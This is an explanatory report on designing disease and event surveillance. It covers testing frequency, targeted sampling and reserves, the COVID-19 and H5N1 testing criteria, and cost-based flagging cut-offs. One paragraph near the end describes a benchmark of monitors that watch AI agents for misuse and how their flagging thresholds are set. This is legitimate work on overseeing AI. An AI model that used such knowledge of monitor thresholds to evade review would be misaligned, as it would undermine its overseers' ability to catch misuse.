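Because *q* is in the denominator, a more sensitive test should be run less often. Doubling *q* cuts both the best frequency and the avoidable costs by 29%. These costs depend on the test only through the ratio *c*<sub>1</sub>/*q*, so a test that is twice as likely to detect a case is worth up to twice the price.

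If one sample can reveal several pathogens, the operator calculates *λc*<sub>2</sub>*r*/(*c*<sub>1</sub>*q*) for each, adds the results, and takes the square root of the sum. A laboratory that looks for four equally threatening pathogens in the same sample should therefore test twice as often as it would for one of them alone.

### What breaks the rule

The rule uses only the average growth rate, but an outbreak's size at detection rises exponentially with *r*Δ when *r*Δ is large. Suppose that in the example one outbreak in 100 grows ten times as fast as the others. With tests every 2.2 days, these fast outbreaks reach about 330 cases on average and cause only a small part of the total harm. With weekly tests they reach nearly 16,000 cases on average, and this 1% of outbreaks causes more than twice as many cases as the other 99%. In simulations with a long tail of fast-growing pathogens,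 Olejarz and colleagues also found that costs rose steeply once testing became less frequent than the optimum. An operator who is unsure about growth rates should therefore test more often than the rule suggests.

Harm can also rise faster than the number of cases, for instance when a large outbreak fills the hospitals. Olejarz and colleagues find that tests should be more frequent if harm is proportional to the square of the number of cases. The avoidable harm is then roughly proportional to Δ², and at the best interval the operator spends twice as much on tests as the avoidable harm costs. If an outbreak of 23 cases does the same harm as in the example, but harm grows with the square of the number of cases, the best interval falls from 2.2 days to 1.4.

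False positives, by contrast, are a reason to test less often, because each test risks a needless response. If that risk is 2% and the response costs $50,000, it adds an expected $1,000 to the $500 price of a test, and the best interval lengthens to 3.9 days. A more specific test might cost more but lead to fewer needless responses, so it could lengthen or shorten the best interval.

The assumption that officials stop an outbreak immediately is unrealistic too. If they take a week to stop it, cases in the example double in that time, which doubles the harm per case at detection and shortens the best interval to 1.6 days. The effect is similar if each outbreak has a 50% chance of leaving behind one infection that starts another, because there are then twice as many outbreaks to find.

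The rule also minimises a long-run average, but few programmes last long enough for their results to approach it. With one outbreak every 1,000 days on average, 69% of years have no new outbreak, and in those years the programme seems to have achieved nothing. Olejarz and colleagues suggest that an operator who is mainly worried about an exceptionally harmful outbreak should test more often than would minimise the average.

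### When the laboratory can examine each sample more thoroughly

The square-root rule treats *q* as fixed, but a laboratory that takes fewer samples can often examine each one more thoroughly. *NAO Cost Estimate MVP* (Rice, 2024) analyses this case for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material in samples such as wastewater. Each sample costs about $500 to collect and prepare, and a billion *reads*, or short stretches of genetic sequence, cost about $5,000. The aim is to find the cheapest way to detect a virus by the time it has infected 1% of the population, assuming infections double weekly.

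Detection requires 100 reads from the virus. If the laboratory samples half as often, it can sequence each sample about twice as deeply and collect nearly as many of these reads. The best interval then depends on the cube root of the inputs, so an eightfold error in one of them changes it only by a factor of two. For samples taken at a single moment, the best interval is about six days. With Rice's figures, sampling at that interval costs around $1,550 a day. Sampling weekly costs almost the same, sampling every two weeks costs 10% more and sampling daily costs 24% more. For samples collected continuously between tests, the best interval is only 2.7 days, because a longer collection period includes more material from the early days, when the virus was rarer.

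Sequencing accounts for about 95% of the cost at a six-day interval, so the share of reads that come from the virus matters much more than the interval. That share is uncertain even for a known virus. If it were a tenth of what Rice assumed, the programme would cost more than $14,000 a day at any interval.

Delay after sampling also makes sequencing more expensive. In Rice's first example, cases double in the week between taking a sample and detecting the virus. In his second, cases double twice a week and the delay is two weeks, so they multiply 16-fold. To meet the same 1% target, the laboratory has to detect the virus when it is eight times rarer than in the first example, so sequencing costs about eight times as much.

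### When is a faster test worth paying for?

A faster test, meaning one with a shorter detection lag, often costs more, so the operator can afford fewer tests. Mastin and colleagues compare the options by calculating the *prevalence at first detection*, the share of hosts that are infected when a test first finds the disease. If inspectors test *N* randomly chosen hosts a day with sensitivity *s* and detection lag *L*, its average is approximately

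*r* × e<sup>*rL*</sup> / (*s* × *N*)

This has the same form as *r*Δ/*q*, with an added factor of e<sup>*rL*</sup> for growth during the lag. The prevalence at detection follows an exponential distribution with this average, so there is a 95% chance of finding the disease before its prevalence reaches three times the average.

For a fixed budget, *N* is inversely proportional to the cost of testing one host, *c*. A dearer, earlier test A therefore beats a cheaper, later test B only if

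(*c*<sub>A</sub>/*s*<sub>A</sub>) / (*c*<sub>B</sub>/*s*<sub>B</sub>) < e<sup>*r*(*L*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>

The left side compares the tests' cost per detected positive, which is the average amount an inspector would spend testing infected hosts to detect one. The right side is how much the epidemic grows in the time test A saves. A test that saves three days is worth up to 52% more per detected positive if cases double every five days, but only 4% more if they double every 50 days.

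Mastin and colleagues applied the rule to *Phytophthora ramorum* on British rhododendrons. Visiting a shrub costs £10, and a portable field test adds £6. The field test detects 53% of infected shrubs, while visual inspection detects 65%. The cost per detected positive is therefore £30.19 for the field test and £15.38 for visual inspection, a ratio of 1.96. The field test detects an infection 11 days earlier, but the disease grows at only 0.0033 a day, so earlier detection reduces this ratio by a factor of only 1.04. The field test therefore costs 1.9 times as much for the same prevalence at first detection. On a budget of £100 a day, visual inspection would first find the disease at an average prevalence of 0.05%, compared with 0.10% for the field test.

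The field test would be the better choice only if the growth rate exceeded ln(1.96)/11, or about 0.061 a day. At that rate, the number of infected shrubs would double every 11 days instead of every 210. Even if the device were free, the field test would still be the worse choice, because it misses more infections than the inspectors do. At the current price, a device that detected every infection would only break even.

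The sensitivity estimate for visual inspection may be too high. It comes from a proficiency test of sixteen inspectors, and Mastin and colleagues left out the six who did worst, assuming that a real programme would use its best people. This choice has little effect on the conclusion, since visual inspection would remain cheaper unless its sensitivity fell below about 34%. The conclusion applies only to replacing visual inspection with the device, not to checking suspicious lesions, for which inspectors already use a version of it.

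In any one outbreak, chance affects the prevalence at first detection more than the choice of test does. Mastin and colleagues simulated the field test and visual inspection on the same budget and paired individual runs at random. In 95% of the pairs, the prevalence at first detection with the field test was between about one-twentieth and 73 times that with visual inspection. By the same exponential model, the worse test would find the disease at a lower prevalence in about one outbreak in three, so officials would learn little about which test to buy from comparing them in a single outbreak.

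### How much is the information worth?

Both rules above are ways to reduce the cost of surveillance, and both assume that it is worthwhile. *Value-of-information* analysis is a way to decide whether to do it at all. The value of a piece of information is the average loss that a decision-maker avoids by having it before deciding, so information that could not change any decision is worth nothing. The value of perfect information, here knowing exactly when a disease arrives, is an upper limit on the value of any surveillance.

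*Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance* (Impalli, Bergland and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to decide how many sites to monitor and how often. Its simulation had two connected populations of 5,000 people, each with its own wastewater site. On each testing day, a laboratory took ten samples from a site, and a single positive sample shut down both populations and ended the outbreak.

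When people mixed little between the two places, monitoring both sites was best. With more mixing, an outbreak in either place soon reached the other, so it became cheaper to monitor only one site and test it more often. If the disease spread faster in one population, it was better to keep the site there. A higher setup cost per site made a single site preferable at lower levels of mixing. Monitoring a single site could help where few people have sewers. In Kenya, only 8.5% of residents were connected to a wastewater system in 2020, but a monitored city might provide warning for nearby areas if enough people travel between them.

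The advantage of a single site depended on a low false-positive rate. When each sample had a 2% chance of a false positive, monitoring both sites was best again, and total costs were higher. With ten samples, that rate gives an 18% chance of at least one false positive on a testing day. Requiring two positive samples reduces the chance of a false alarm to 1.6%, and in the simulation it also reduced total costs. Requiring three raised costs again, because the laboratory missed too many real outbreaks. If false positives and needless shutdowns were costly enough, the best policy was no surveillance.

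More mixing between the two populations could make surveillance more or less valuable, because it led to earlier detection but also spread the disease to more people, and either effect could be larger. Each population also benefited when the other tested more often, so two cities that plan separately can choose a worse combination of sites and frequencies than they would if they planned together.

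The amounts in these simulations are illustrative, so the study supports the general pattern more than any particular testing frequency. It also exaggerates the benefit of wastewater monitoring by assuming that, without surveillance, the disease infects everyone before the authorities act. In reality, doctors would usually notice an outbreak much earlier. Impalli and colleagues point out that they also leave out benefits not tied to a shutdown, such as learning how a virus evolves, which biases the estimate in the other direction.

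*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, compares three complete surveillance designs. All three identify unknown pathogens by sequencing whatever genetic material is in a sample. Patients' symptoms prompt sequencing in the syndromic design, and readings from wearable sensors prompt it in the wearable design. The environmental design samples continuously and increases its effort when other sources report a possible outbreak. The simulated population resembles a deployed military force that already has standard diagnostic tests and can investigate outbreaks.

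For a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2, the environmental design improved detection most, followed by the wearable design. Their lead over the syndromic design shrank if the disease was highly transmissible, if few infections were asymptomatic or if people became infectious soon after infection. In those conditions patients appear quickly, so waiting for them delays detection less. The ranking therefore depends on which pathogen the buyer expects. It also depends on how well sequencing works in practice, which is so uncertain that Demarsh and colleagues recommend a limited deployment to measure its costs and performance.

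### Is earlier detection worth buying?

Sceptics argue that hospitals will notice most dangerous outbreaks anyway, so a surveillance system brings detection forward by only days or weeks. In the Wuhan simulation, hospital monitoring gained just three days. Officials may then lose more time than the system saved. Chinese scientists had identified the new coronavirus by 7 January 2020, but the authorities did not lock down Wuhan until 23 January. If cases double every five days, they grow ninefold in those 16 days.

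The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) makes a similar point about sequencing-based surveillance, although it regards the technology as transformative. It warns that without agreed procedures for responding, health departments may fail to act on a real signal, or waste resources and lose public trust by acting on false ones. This objection is consistent with the square-root rule, which gives a best testing frequency of zero when nobody acts on a detection, because the avoidable cost per case is then zero.

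One argument for faster testing is that a few days matter a great deal when cases grow exponentially. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulation in which a government continually adjusts its restrictions to the latest case counts. Reducing the delay in those counts from 14 days to two cut total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* similarly concludes that delays in the data do more damage than missed infections, and that surveillance programmes should prioritise speed.

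These results show that timely data are valuable to a government that responds to them, but sceptics doubt that governments do respond. The results also concern the control of an epidemic that officials already know about. Detecting a new epidemic sooner could bring a smaller benefit, because officials may want more evidence before they impose any restrictions.

Some economic studies address the objection more directly by modelling a specific response. In *The Value of Environmental Surveillance for Pandemic Response*, Nascimento de Lima, Lim and colleagues (2024) estimate that environmental surveillance could reduce first-year deaths in a new pandemic like COVID-19 from 149 to 132 per 100,000 people, with a net benefit of $1,620 per person. Even this favourable estimate is only an 11% reduction in deaths. The benefit also depends on a pandemic occurring, so if the chance of one is 2% a year,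 the expected benefit is about $32 per person per year.

*Cost-effectiveness of wastewater-based environmental surveillance for SARS-CoV-2* considers two cities with much smaller health budgets, Blantyre in Malawi and Kathmandu in Nepal. In the simulation, a new variant arrives, and wastewater data lead officials to encourage masks and social distancing earlier than they would with clinical tests alone. Over six months, this saves about 600 years of healthy life in Blantyre and 300 in Kathmandu. The study values a healthy year at $61 in Malawi and $249 in Nepal. At those values, surveillance and the earlier response together are worthwhile only if their net extra cost over the six months is below about $37,000 in Blantyre and $75,000 in Kathmandu. The costs include work lost to the restrictions, so the result depends on both how early the warning comes and how disruptive the response is.

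A health department can also spend money on responding faster instead of testing more. In the worked example, where cases double every week, testing twice as often roughly halves the avoidable cases at detection and costs an extra $224 a day, or about $82,000 a year. Acting a week sooner after detection has about the same effect on the final size of the outbreak. If a department can respond a week sooner for less than $82,000 a year, perhaps by agreeing in advance who may order which measures, it should do so before buying more tests.

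The case for early detection is strongest for diseases that spread for a long time without obvious symptoms. Hospitals provide little warning of these, so surveillance can detect them months or years earlier, as the simulated 110-week gain for HIV/AIDS suggests. The sceptics' argument applies mainly to fast, conspicuous diseases, for which Demarsh and colleagues also found the smallest advantage from environmental and wearable surveillance. How much to spend therefore depends partly on how likely a slow, silent pandemic is compared with a fast, obvious one, and there is very little historical evidence for estimating this.

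## Which cases should be tested when most cannot be?

A fixed number of tests finds more positives when used on cases that are more likely to be positive. Epidemiologists call this *risk-based* or *targeted* sampling. The risk group can be a category, such as recent travellers, or all the cases that a classifier scores highly.

### Canaries and sentinels

Targeting can also help an operator detect a rise in positives when some positives are normal. In *Efficient Sampling in Disease Surveillance through Subpopulations*, Stoepker (2024) proves that, under some assumptions, the sample needed from a group is inversely proportional to the group's usual base rate, so high-risk groups need smaller samples.

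Suppose 0.1% of a population normally carries an infection, compared with 1% of a high-risk group, and an outbreak doubles both shares. A random sample of 10,000 people would then contain about 20 infected people instead of the usual 10. An alarm threshold of 16 infected people would give an 84% chance of detecting the outbreak and a 5% chance of a false alarm without one. A sample of 1,000 people from the high-risk group has the same expected counts, 10 and 20, so it performs about equally well with a tenth of the tests.

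Testing the high-risk group works only if the outbreak multiplies infections there at least as much as elsewhere. If it instead raises the infected share of every group by 0.1 percentage points, the high-risk group's share goes only from 1% to 1.1%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The operator would then have to test about 70,000 people from that group to detect the outbreak as well as by testing 10,000 people at random.

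Stoepker's main example is travellers to tropical countries, who may catch local diseases more easily than residents because they have less resistance. Stoepker argues that monitoring travellers can be more efficient than sampling residents, though researchers often treat it as a convenient substitute.

A group can also be worth testing because it reveals the event sooner. The bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* can kill olive trees, but an infected tree takes about 15 months on average to show symptoms and can infect others in the meantime. Madagascan periwinkle, a small flowering plant, shows symptoms after about seven weeks. *Using ‘sentinel’ plants to improve early detection of invasive plant pathogens* (Lovell-Read, Parnell and colleagues, 2023) simulated olive groves with periwinkles planted among the trees as *sentinels*. Inspecting the periwinkles instead of the olives shortens the detection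 lag by about 13 months. If infections doubled every six months, they would grow more than fourfold in that time.

However, a plant in which the disease develops faster also tends to spread it earlier. Researchers have little data on how much periwinkles would add to the spread, so the simulation used a deliberately pessimistic value. Sentinel periwinkles could still substantially reduce the expected share of infected olives at detection, especially when inspectors could examine only a few plants. The benefit depended on the number of periwinkles and on how inspectors divided their effort, and inspecting both species was sometimes better than inspecting periwinkles alone.

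### When the rule excludes the cases that matter

If the screening rule never selects a certain kind of case, the capture probability for those cases is zero, and neither a better test nor more testing can change that.

In early 2020, the CDC used symptoms and possible exposure to decide who in the US should be tested for COVID-19. In January, it recommended testing people who had a fever and symptoms of lower respiratory illness, and who had also been in Wuhan or in close contact with a confirmed or suspected patient. In February, it added travellers from the rest of mainland China if they were ill enough to need hospital care, as McGovern, Stenger and colleagues (2021) describe in *Demographic, clinical, and epidemiologic characteristics of persons under investigation*.

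The rule was narrow because most known infections were in China and tests were scarce. The kits the CDC had sent to other laboratories had a flawed component, so nearly all samples had to go to the agency in Atlanta. By 27 February it had tested fewer than 500 people, while South Korea had tested more than 66,000, according to KFF Health News' *New California Coronavirus Case Reveals Problems with U.S. Testing Protocols* (2020).

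Testing under the rule also found the kind of case it was meant to find. Between 21 January and 23 February, doctors diagnosed 14 cases in the United States, not counting people brought home from affected areas. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19* (Schuchat, 2020) reports that 12 were in travellers from China and two were in household contacts of known patients. According to Liu and colleagues, the first case found in most US states was also linked to travel. But the 14 cases were very weak evidence that the virus was not spreading among other people, because hardly anyone else qualified for a test.

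The first known exception was a woman in her 40s from Solano County, California, who fell ill on 13 February. A local hospital transferred her to UC Davis Medical Center, where she needed a ventilator within a day. Tests for other infections found no clear cause, and her doctors suspected COVID-19. But she had not been to China or met anyone with a known risk, so public health officials did not pursue a test, according to UC Davis Health's *Solving a medical mystery and changing CDC screenings for COVID-19* (2020). The CDC asked for one four days later, and the hospital announced the positive result on 26 February.

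She may have qualified for testing from the start. McGovern and colleagues report that on 12 February the CDC added a criterion for severe unexplained respiratory illness, regardless of exposure, but only in a footnote. Two days after her diagnosis, the agency moved it into the main table in its *Update and Interim Guidance on Outbreak of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020). Officials can therefore apply a narrower rule than the written one.

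The new criteria also covered travellers from Iran, Italy, Japan and South Korea. They still left out people with mild symptoms and no known exposure, although early research from China suggested that about 80% of diagnosed patients had only mild symptoms.

McGovern and colleagues later analysed 544 people whom US laboratories had tested by the end of February. Of the 411 with a travel exposure, 19 (about 5%) were positive. The 48 with no known exposure were supposedly at low risk, but 12 (25%) were positive, all identified on or after 23 February. That rate can't be generalised to all unexposed patients, because doctors had chosen these 48 largely for being seriously ill and tested most of them after the virus had begun to spread.

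### How long did the virus spread unseen?

*Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman and colleagues, 2020) combined genetic evidence with tests on stored tissue. Genetic differences between early samples from the Seattle area suggest that most came from a single virus that began circulating between 18 January and 9 February, most likely around 1 February, about three and a half weeks before the California diagnosis. The tissue tests showed that two people in Santa Clara County, California, had died with the virus by 17 February. Neither had recently travelled abroad, and one had fallen ill on 31 January.

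A broader rule might not have found the virus much sooner, though. The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting samples from people with respiratory illness since 2018, and its researchers later tested the stored samples for the coronavirus. All 5,270 samples from 1 January to 20 February were negative because the virus was still too rare for a programme of that size to detect, and the first positive sample dated from 21 February. Testing every sample on arrival would have found the virus only about five days before the California diagnosis.

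The narrow rule became more harmful as the virus spread. In the Seattle samples, the share of positives rose from 0.6% to 1.6% within a week. Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, estimate that testing may have detected fewer than 10% of locally acquired infections with symptoms over about a month. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, which also counts infections without symptoms, estimates that US testing had detected about 9 in 1,000 infections by 8 March (90% interval: 1 to 35). These low figures reflect the shortage of tests as well as the criteria.

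Systems that did not depend on travel history also gave no warning. Emergency departments in 14 of the counties with early local cases saw no substantial increase in COVID-like illness before 28 February, partly because it was flu season.

The risk group was also out of date. After the first travel restrictions, air journeys from China fell from about 506,000 in January to 70,000 in February. That month, 1.74 million travellers arrived from Europe's Schengen countries, where the virus was spreading rapidly, and genetic evidence later pointed to several introductions from Europe. Until the last days of February, these travellers qualified for a test only if they had been to China, had met a known patient or, under the footnote of 12 February, had an unexplained severe respiratory illness.

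### H5N1 and the case for testing everyone with influenza

Health officials now face a similar choice with H5N1 bird flu, which has been spreading among US dairy cattle since 2024. They mainly look for human cases among people who have had contact with infected animals. By August 2025, 67 of the 70 confirmed US cases had a known animal exposure. This is weak evidence for the policy, because a programme that mostly tests exposed people would find few cases among others even if the virus were spreading there.

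Other patients also have some chance of being detected, because routine surveillance examines some influenza samples from the general population and tests for H5 when it cannot identify a seasonal subtype. It had found six H5 cases among 204,843 samples, or 0.003%.

A laboratory at Stanford Health Care in California looked for cases that this system might miss by testing every usable influenza A sample for H5, regardless of the patient's exposure. Higerd-Rusli, Karan and colleagues (2025) report two positives among 4,488 samples (0.04%) in *One confirmed and one potential human case of influenza A(H5N1)*. One came from a 14-month-old girl with mild symptoms who had not been near farm animals or drunk raw milk. A state laboratory confirmed her result, and the virus's genes closely matched those of the dairy-cattle strain.

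The other was a 79-year-old man whose sample contained very little viral material. It tested positive repeatedly at Stanford but negative at the state and CDC laboratories, and too little was left for sequencing. *Tradeoffs between targeted and expanded testing strategies for influenza A(H5N1)* (Green, 2026) calls this a probable case, but Higerd-Rusli and colleagues say it doesn't strictly meet the CDC's definition of a confirmed, probable or even suspected case.

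That uncertainty matters because the numbers are so small. If the true rate were the 0.003% from routine surveillance, 4,488 samples would contain at least one positive about 12% of the time, and two or more less than 1% of the time. The study is weak evidence that routine surveillance misses much if only the girl's case counts, but if both cases count, it would be fairly strong evidence that H5 was more common among these patients, although they also lived near counties with many dairy farms.

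Even the confirmed result may not have come from an infection. Both patients had other respiratory viruses that could explain their symptoms, and neither had the inflamed eyes typical of infected dairy workers. Much of the US milk supply contains fragments of H5 genetic material, so Higerd-Rusli and colleagues suggest the patients may have had traces of milk in their noses and throats.

Supporters of exposure-based testing point to such ambiguous results. At a base rate of 0.003%, a test that wrongly flags one sample in 5,000 would produce about seven false positives for every true one. Universal testing also needs staff, reagents and a suitable test, and regulators have not cleared an H5 test that most hospital laboratories could buy. The Stanford results are also reassuring, because even with two true cases in 4,488, it is unlikely that more than 0.14% of comparable influenza patients had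 H5.

Supporters of broader testing reply that a rule based on exposure works only if officials know how people are catching the virus. If H5N1 began to spread between people, many patients would have had no contact with animals, and officials would need to detect that spread while containment was still possible. Green argues that narrow criteria delayed recognition of wider spread in both the 2009 influenza and COVID-19 pandemics.

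Green also describes a circular problem. Officials want evidence of spread outside the risk group before they pay for broader testing, but they may need broader testing to find that evidence. He favours a compromise that Higerd-Rusli and colleagues also propose, in which laboratories test more widely in places with infected herds. This would catch people who don't know they were exposed. It would not help with an outbreak that began somewhere else, for instance after an infected traveller arrived in a city without dairy farms.

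### Keeping some tests for random cases

An operator can avoid the circularity by reserving part of the budget in advance for tests outside the risk group. Suppose a health system sees 100,000 patients a week, 2,000 of them in a risk group, and can run 1,000 perfect tests. An outbreak occurs either entirely inside the group or entirely outside it, and cases double every five days. The table uses the logarithmic rule to compare the detection delay with the delay if everyone were tested.

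| Weekly tests | Capture probability inside | Capture probability outside | Extra delay inside | Extra delay outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 1% | 1% | 33 days | 33 days |
| 1,000 in the risk group | 50% | 0% | 5 days | never found |
| 900 in the group, 100 outside | 45% | 0.10% | 6 days | 50 days |
| 500 in the group, 500 outside | 25% | 0.51% | 10 days | 38 days |

Moving 100 tests out of the risk group delays detection inside the group by less than a day and lets the operator find an outbreak outside it after about 50 days instead of never. Compared with purely random testing, the operator finds an outbreak outside the group only 17 days later and one inside it 27 days earlier.

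The best size for this reserve depends on what the operator wants to minimise. To minimise the average delay, the share of tests reserved for cases outside the group should equal the probability that the outbreak will start outside it. If that probability is 10%, the reserve should be 10% of tests.

If harm is proportional to the number of cases, the reserve of tests outside the group should be much larger, because outbreaks there grow large before anyone finds them. With the 10% reserve, the average size at detection is about two cases inside the group but 980 outside it. If the chance of an outside outbreak is 10%, the overall average is about 100 cases, the same as with purely random tests. The average is lowest, at 20 cases, when 70% of tests go outside the group. In this example, most of the tests should go to the risk group only if the chance of an outside outbreak is below 2%.

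This calculation assumes that only testing would reveal the outbreak. If doctors would notice an outside outbreak at about 200 cases on average, the best reserve falls from 70% to about 55%.

The complete failure in the second row also depends on the outbreak staying outside the group. If it affected members and non-members equally, 2% of cases would be in the group and the tests would catch half of those, giving a capture probability of 1%, the same as for random testing. Targeting does worse than random testing only if the group has less than its proportional share of cases. This is unlikely to be a serious problem for a group such as people in their twenties, who will catch most diseases that spread widely. The risk is much greater when the group is people exposed to the suspected source, because those infected in any other way are usually outside it.

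A random reserve also gives an unbiased estimate of the base rate outside the group, which targeted tests can't do. But at 100 tests a week, a year without a positive would rule out only base rates above about 0.06%. The reserve limits false positives too. If the test wrongly flags one sample in 1,000, the reserve produces one false positive every ten weeks on average, whereas testing everyone outside the group would produce 98 a week.

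### Why do some models favour a single group?

The best design in some models has no reserve at all. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2017), in *A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts*, studied diseases that insects spread between citrus trees. Because the trees infect the insects and the insects infect the trees, infections in both grow at the same rate, *r*, and the ratio between their prevalences stays constant. If inspectors test *θ*<sub>t</sub> trees and *θ*<sub>i</sub> insects a day, and the prevalence in insects is *k* times that in trees, the average prevalence in trees at first detection is

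*r* / (*θ*<sub>t</sub> + *k* × *θ*<sub>i</sub>)

One insect test is therefore worth *k* tree tests, however many of each the inspectors already carry out. If *k* is 3 and an insect costs twice as much to test as a tree, inspectors should test only insects, because they are better value. Testing a mixture is worse than testing only the better-value option, unless the two are equally good value. Stoepker reaches a similar conclusion for groups of people when an outbreak multiplies infections by the same factor in each group, since adding people from a lower-risk group only dilutes the sample.

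Lovell-Read, Funk and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions targeting nonsymptomatic cases can be important to prevent local outbreaks*, modelled how officials could divide their efforts between finding people with COVID-19 symptoms and finding infected people without them. Splitting effort between the two was almost always best. In each group, more effort shortens the average time before officials isolate an infected person, but with diminishing returns. One unit of effort cuts this time by 40%, ten units cut it by 73%, and no amount can cut it by more than 80%. After the first few units on one group, it is therefore usually better to start on the other. This was true even though the model assumed that, without extra effort, officials isolated people without symptoms at only a tenth of the rate for people with symptoms.

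The researchers chose this curve partly because it has diminishing returns, so their result partly follows from an assumption. But they also used the model for a different purpose, to study how to stop an imported case from starting an outbreak. A surveillance programme can detect a disease by finding one case in either group, whereas containing it requires preventing enough transmission from both. In the model, an infected person infects three others on average, and about 60% of these infections, or 1.8 per person, come from people without symptoms. An outbreak could therefore keep growing even if officials isolated everyone as soon as symptoms appeared.

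The single-group result for detection also requires that infection passes both ways between the groups and that the operator knows the ratio of their prevalences. Neither was true in February 2020. Travellers could infect US residents, but infections among residents did not increase the number of infected people arriving from China. Testing more of those arrivals would not have revealed the outbreak in Seattle, however large it became.

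## Where should the cut-off for a single case be set, and when does a second test pay?

After choosing which cases to test, the operator must decide what score is high enough to flag a case. The best cut-off depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common positives are.

### Weighing a miss against a false flag

Let *C*<sub>F</sub> be the cost of flagging a negative case, such as a wasted investigation, and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of missing a positive one. If a case has a probability *P* of being positive, flagging it costs (1 − *P*) × *C*<sub>F</sub> on average, and passing it over costs *P* × *C*<sub>M</sub>. Flagging is therefore cheaper when the odds *P*/(1 − *P*) exceed *C*<sub>F</sub>/*C*<sub>M</sub>. By Bayes' rule, these odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the case's score, so the operator should flag the case when

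likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (*C*<sub>F</sub>/*C*<sub>M</sub>)

Suppose the base rate is 1 in 100,000 and a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false flag. The cut-off is then 99,999/10,000, or about 10. A case that only just qualifies has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being positive. An operator with these costs should still flag it, because avoiding one miss is worth up to 10,000 false flags.

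The same condition appears in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026), which covers blood tests. For tests of bovine tuberculosis in Chad, *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests* describes a cut-off that minimises the same weighted sum of misses and false positives.

The table covers 10 million cases, 100 of them positive. It assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for negatives and on 3 for positives. The last column counts each miss as 10,000 false flags and is calculated from unrounded numbers.

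| Cut-off (likelihood ratio) | Positives missed | False flags | Total cost, in false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 668,000 | 735,000 |
| 10 | 23 | 117,000 | 349,000 |
| 100 | 51 | 12,000 | 526,000 |
| No flags at all | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Nobody knows the base rate or the costs of a rare event precisely, and any error in them shifts the cut-off proportionally. In this example, a cut-off ten times too high raises the total cost by about 50%, and one ten times too low roughly doubles it, but either is still better than not screening.

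The rule uses the likelihood ratio of the case's own score. The likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, covers all scores above the cut-off and is usually much higher. At the best cut-off in the table, it is about 66. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* describes a long-standing confusion between the two in the scientific literature. An operator who confused them and lowered the cut-off until a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 10 would get about 950,000 false flags, and the screen would be no better than flagging nobody.

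When a test gives only a yes or a no, the operator can't move the cut-off but can still use the rule to decide whether to act on a flag. The letter *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009) discusses a model that forecast rare, serious outcomes among people on probation or parole in Philadelphia. The base rate was 1.1%, and the city's probation department had judged a miss to be ten times as bad as a false flag, so a flag needed a likelihood ratio of about 9 to be worth acting on. The model would have broken even with a policy of treating everyone as low risk if a miss had been 15 times as bad, which implies that its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 6. By the department's own valuation, acting on them did more harm than good. If a miss had been judged 100 times as bad as a false flag, the model would have reduced the total harm from errors by 38%, and the letter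 suggests that the department may have set its ratio too low.

Medical researchers often avoid naming any costs by choosing the cut-off with the highest *Youden index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1, the first row of the table. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* shows that this choice still implies a cost ratio, which depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it treats a miss as about 100,000 times as bad as a false flag. It also implies that a missed lung cancer matters less in a man than in a woman, because men have the higher base rate. Using data on SARS-CoV-2 antibodies, de Paula and colleagues estimate that a cut-off based on explicit costs would reduce the cost of errors by up to 63% compared with the Youden index, although the reduction depends on the costs they assumed.

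They also warn that the base rate must come from the population the operator will screen, not from the data used to develop the test. Developers often collect about as many positives as negatives. An operator who used the 50% from such a dataset as the base rate would calculate a cut-off of 1/10,000 instead of 10 and flag almost everyone.

### When reviewers can handle only so many cases

Many operators can't quantify the harm from a missed positive but do know how many cases their staff can review. They can rank the cases by score and flag that many from the top. If higher scores always mean higher likelihood ratios, no other way of choosing the same number of cases finds more positives.

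*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors that watch AI agents for misuse. It fixes the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts a monitor may flag, and measures how many harmful ones the monitor then finds. When harmful transcripts are rare, nearly all flags are false, so the false-positive rate determines the reviewers' workload. The operator can set the cut-off from harmless transcripts alone, without knowing the base rate.

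A limit on reviews still implies a cost ratio. In the bell-curve example, reviewers who can examine 10,000 of the 10 million cases would find 46 of the 100 positives. The cut-off would be a likelihood ratio of about 118. The next case in the queue would then have a 1 in 850 chance of being positive, so finding one more positive would take about 850 more reviews. If a miss costs as much as 10,000 reviews, the operator should hire more reviewers, but if it costs only as much as 100, some of the existing reviewers' time would be better spent on other work.

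Flagging a fixed share of cases means that a surge in positives raises the cut-off, because more cases get high scores. Reviewers then pass over cases that they would have examined a week earlier. The number of flags stays the same, so the surge shows up only in the share of flags that reviewers confirm.

### A miss costs less if the source will produce more cases

A screen that misses an isolated event has no later chance to catch it, but an infected herd or a persistent fraudster will produce further cases, each of which is another chance to find the source. If the screen captures each case independently with probability *p*, it takes an average of 1/*p* further cases, up to and including the next one it captures, however many it has already missed. The harm from a miss is then only the harm done by those further cases.

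Suppose a source would produce 100 cases if nobody ever found it, each case does $500 of harm, and a false flag costs $5. If a miss costs the whole $50,000, the cost ratio is 10,000 and the cut-off is 10. But if the screen captures a third of all cases, a miss leads to only three further cases on average, or $1,500 of harm. The cost ratio then falls to 300, and the cut-off rises to about 330.

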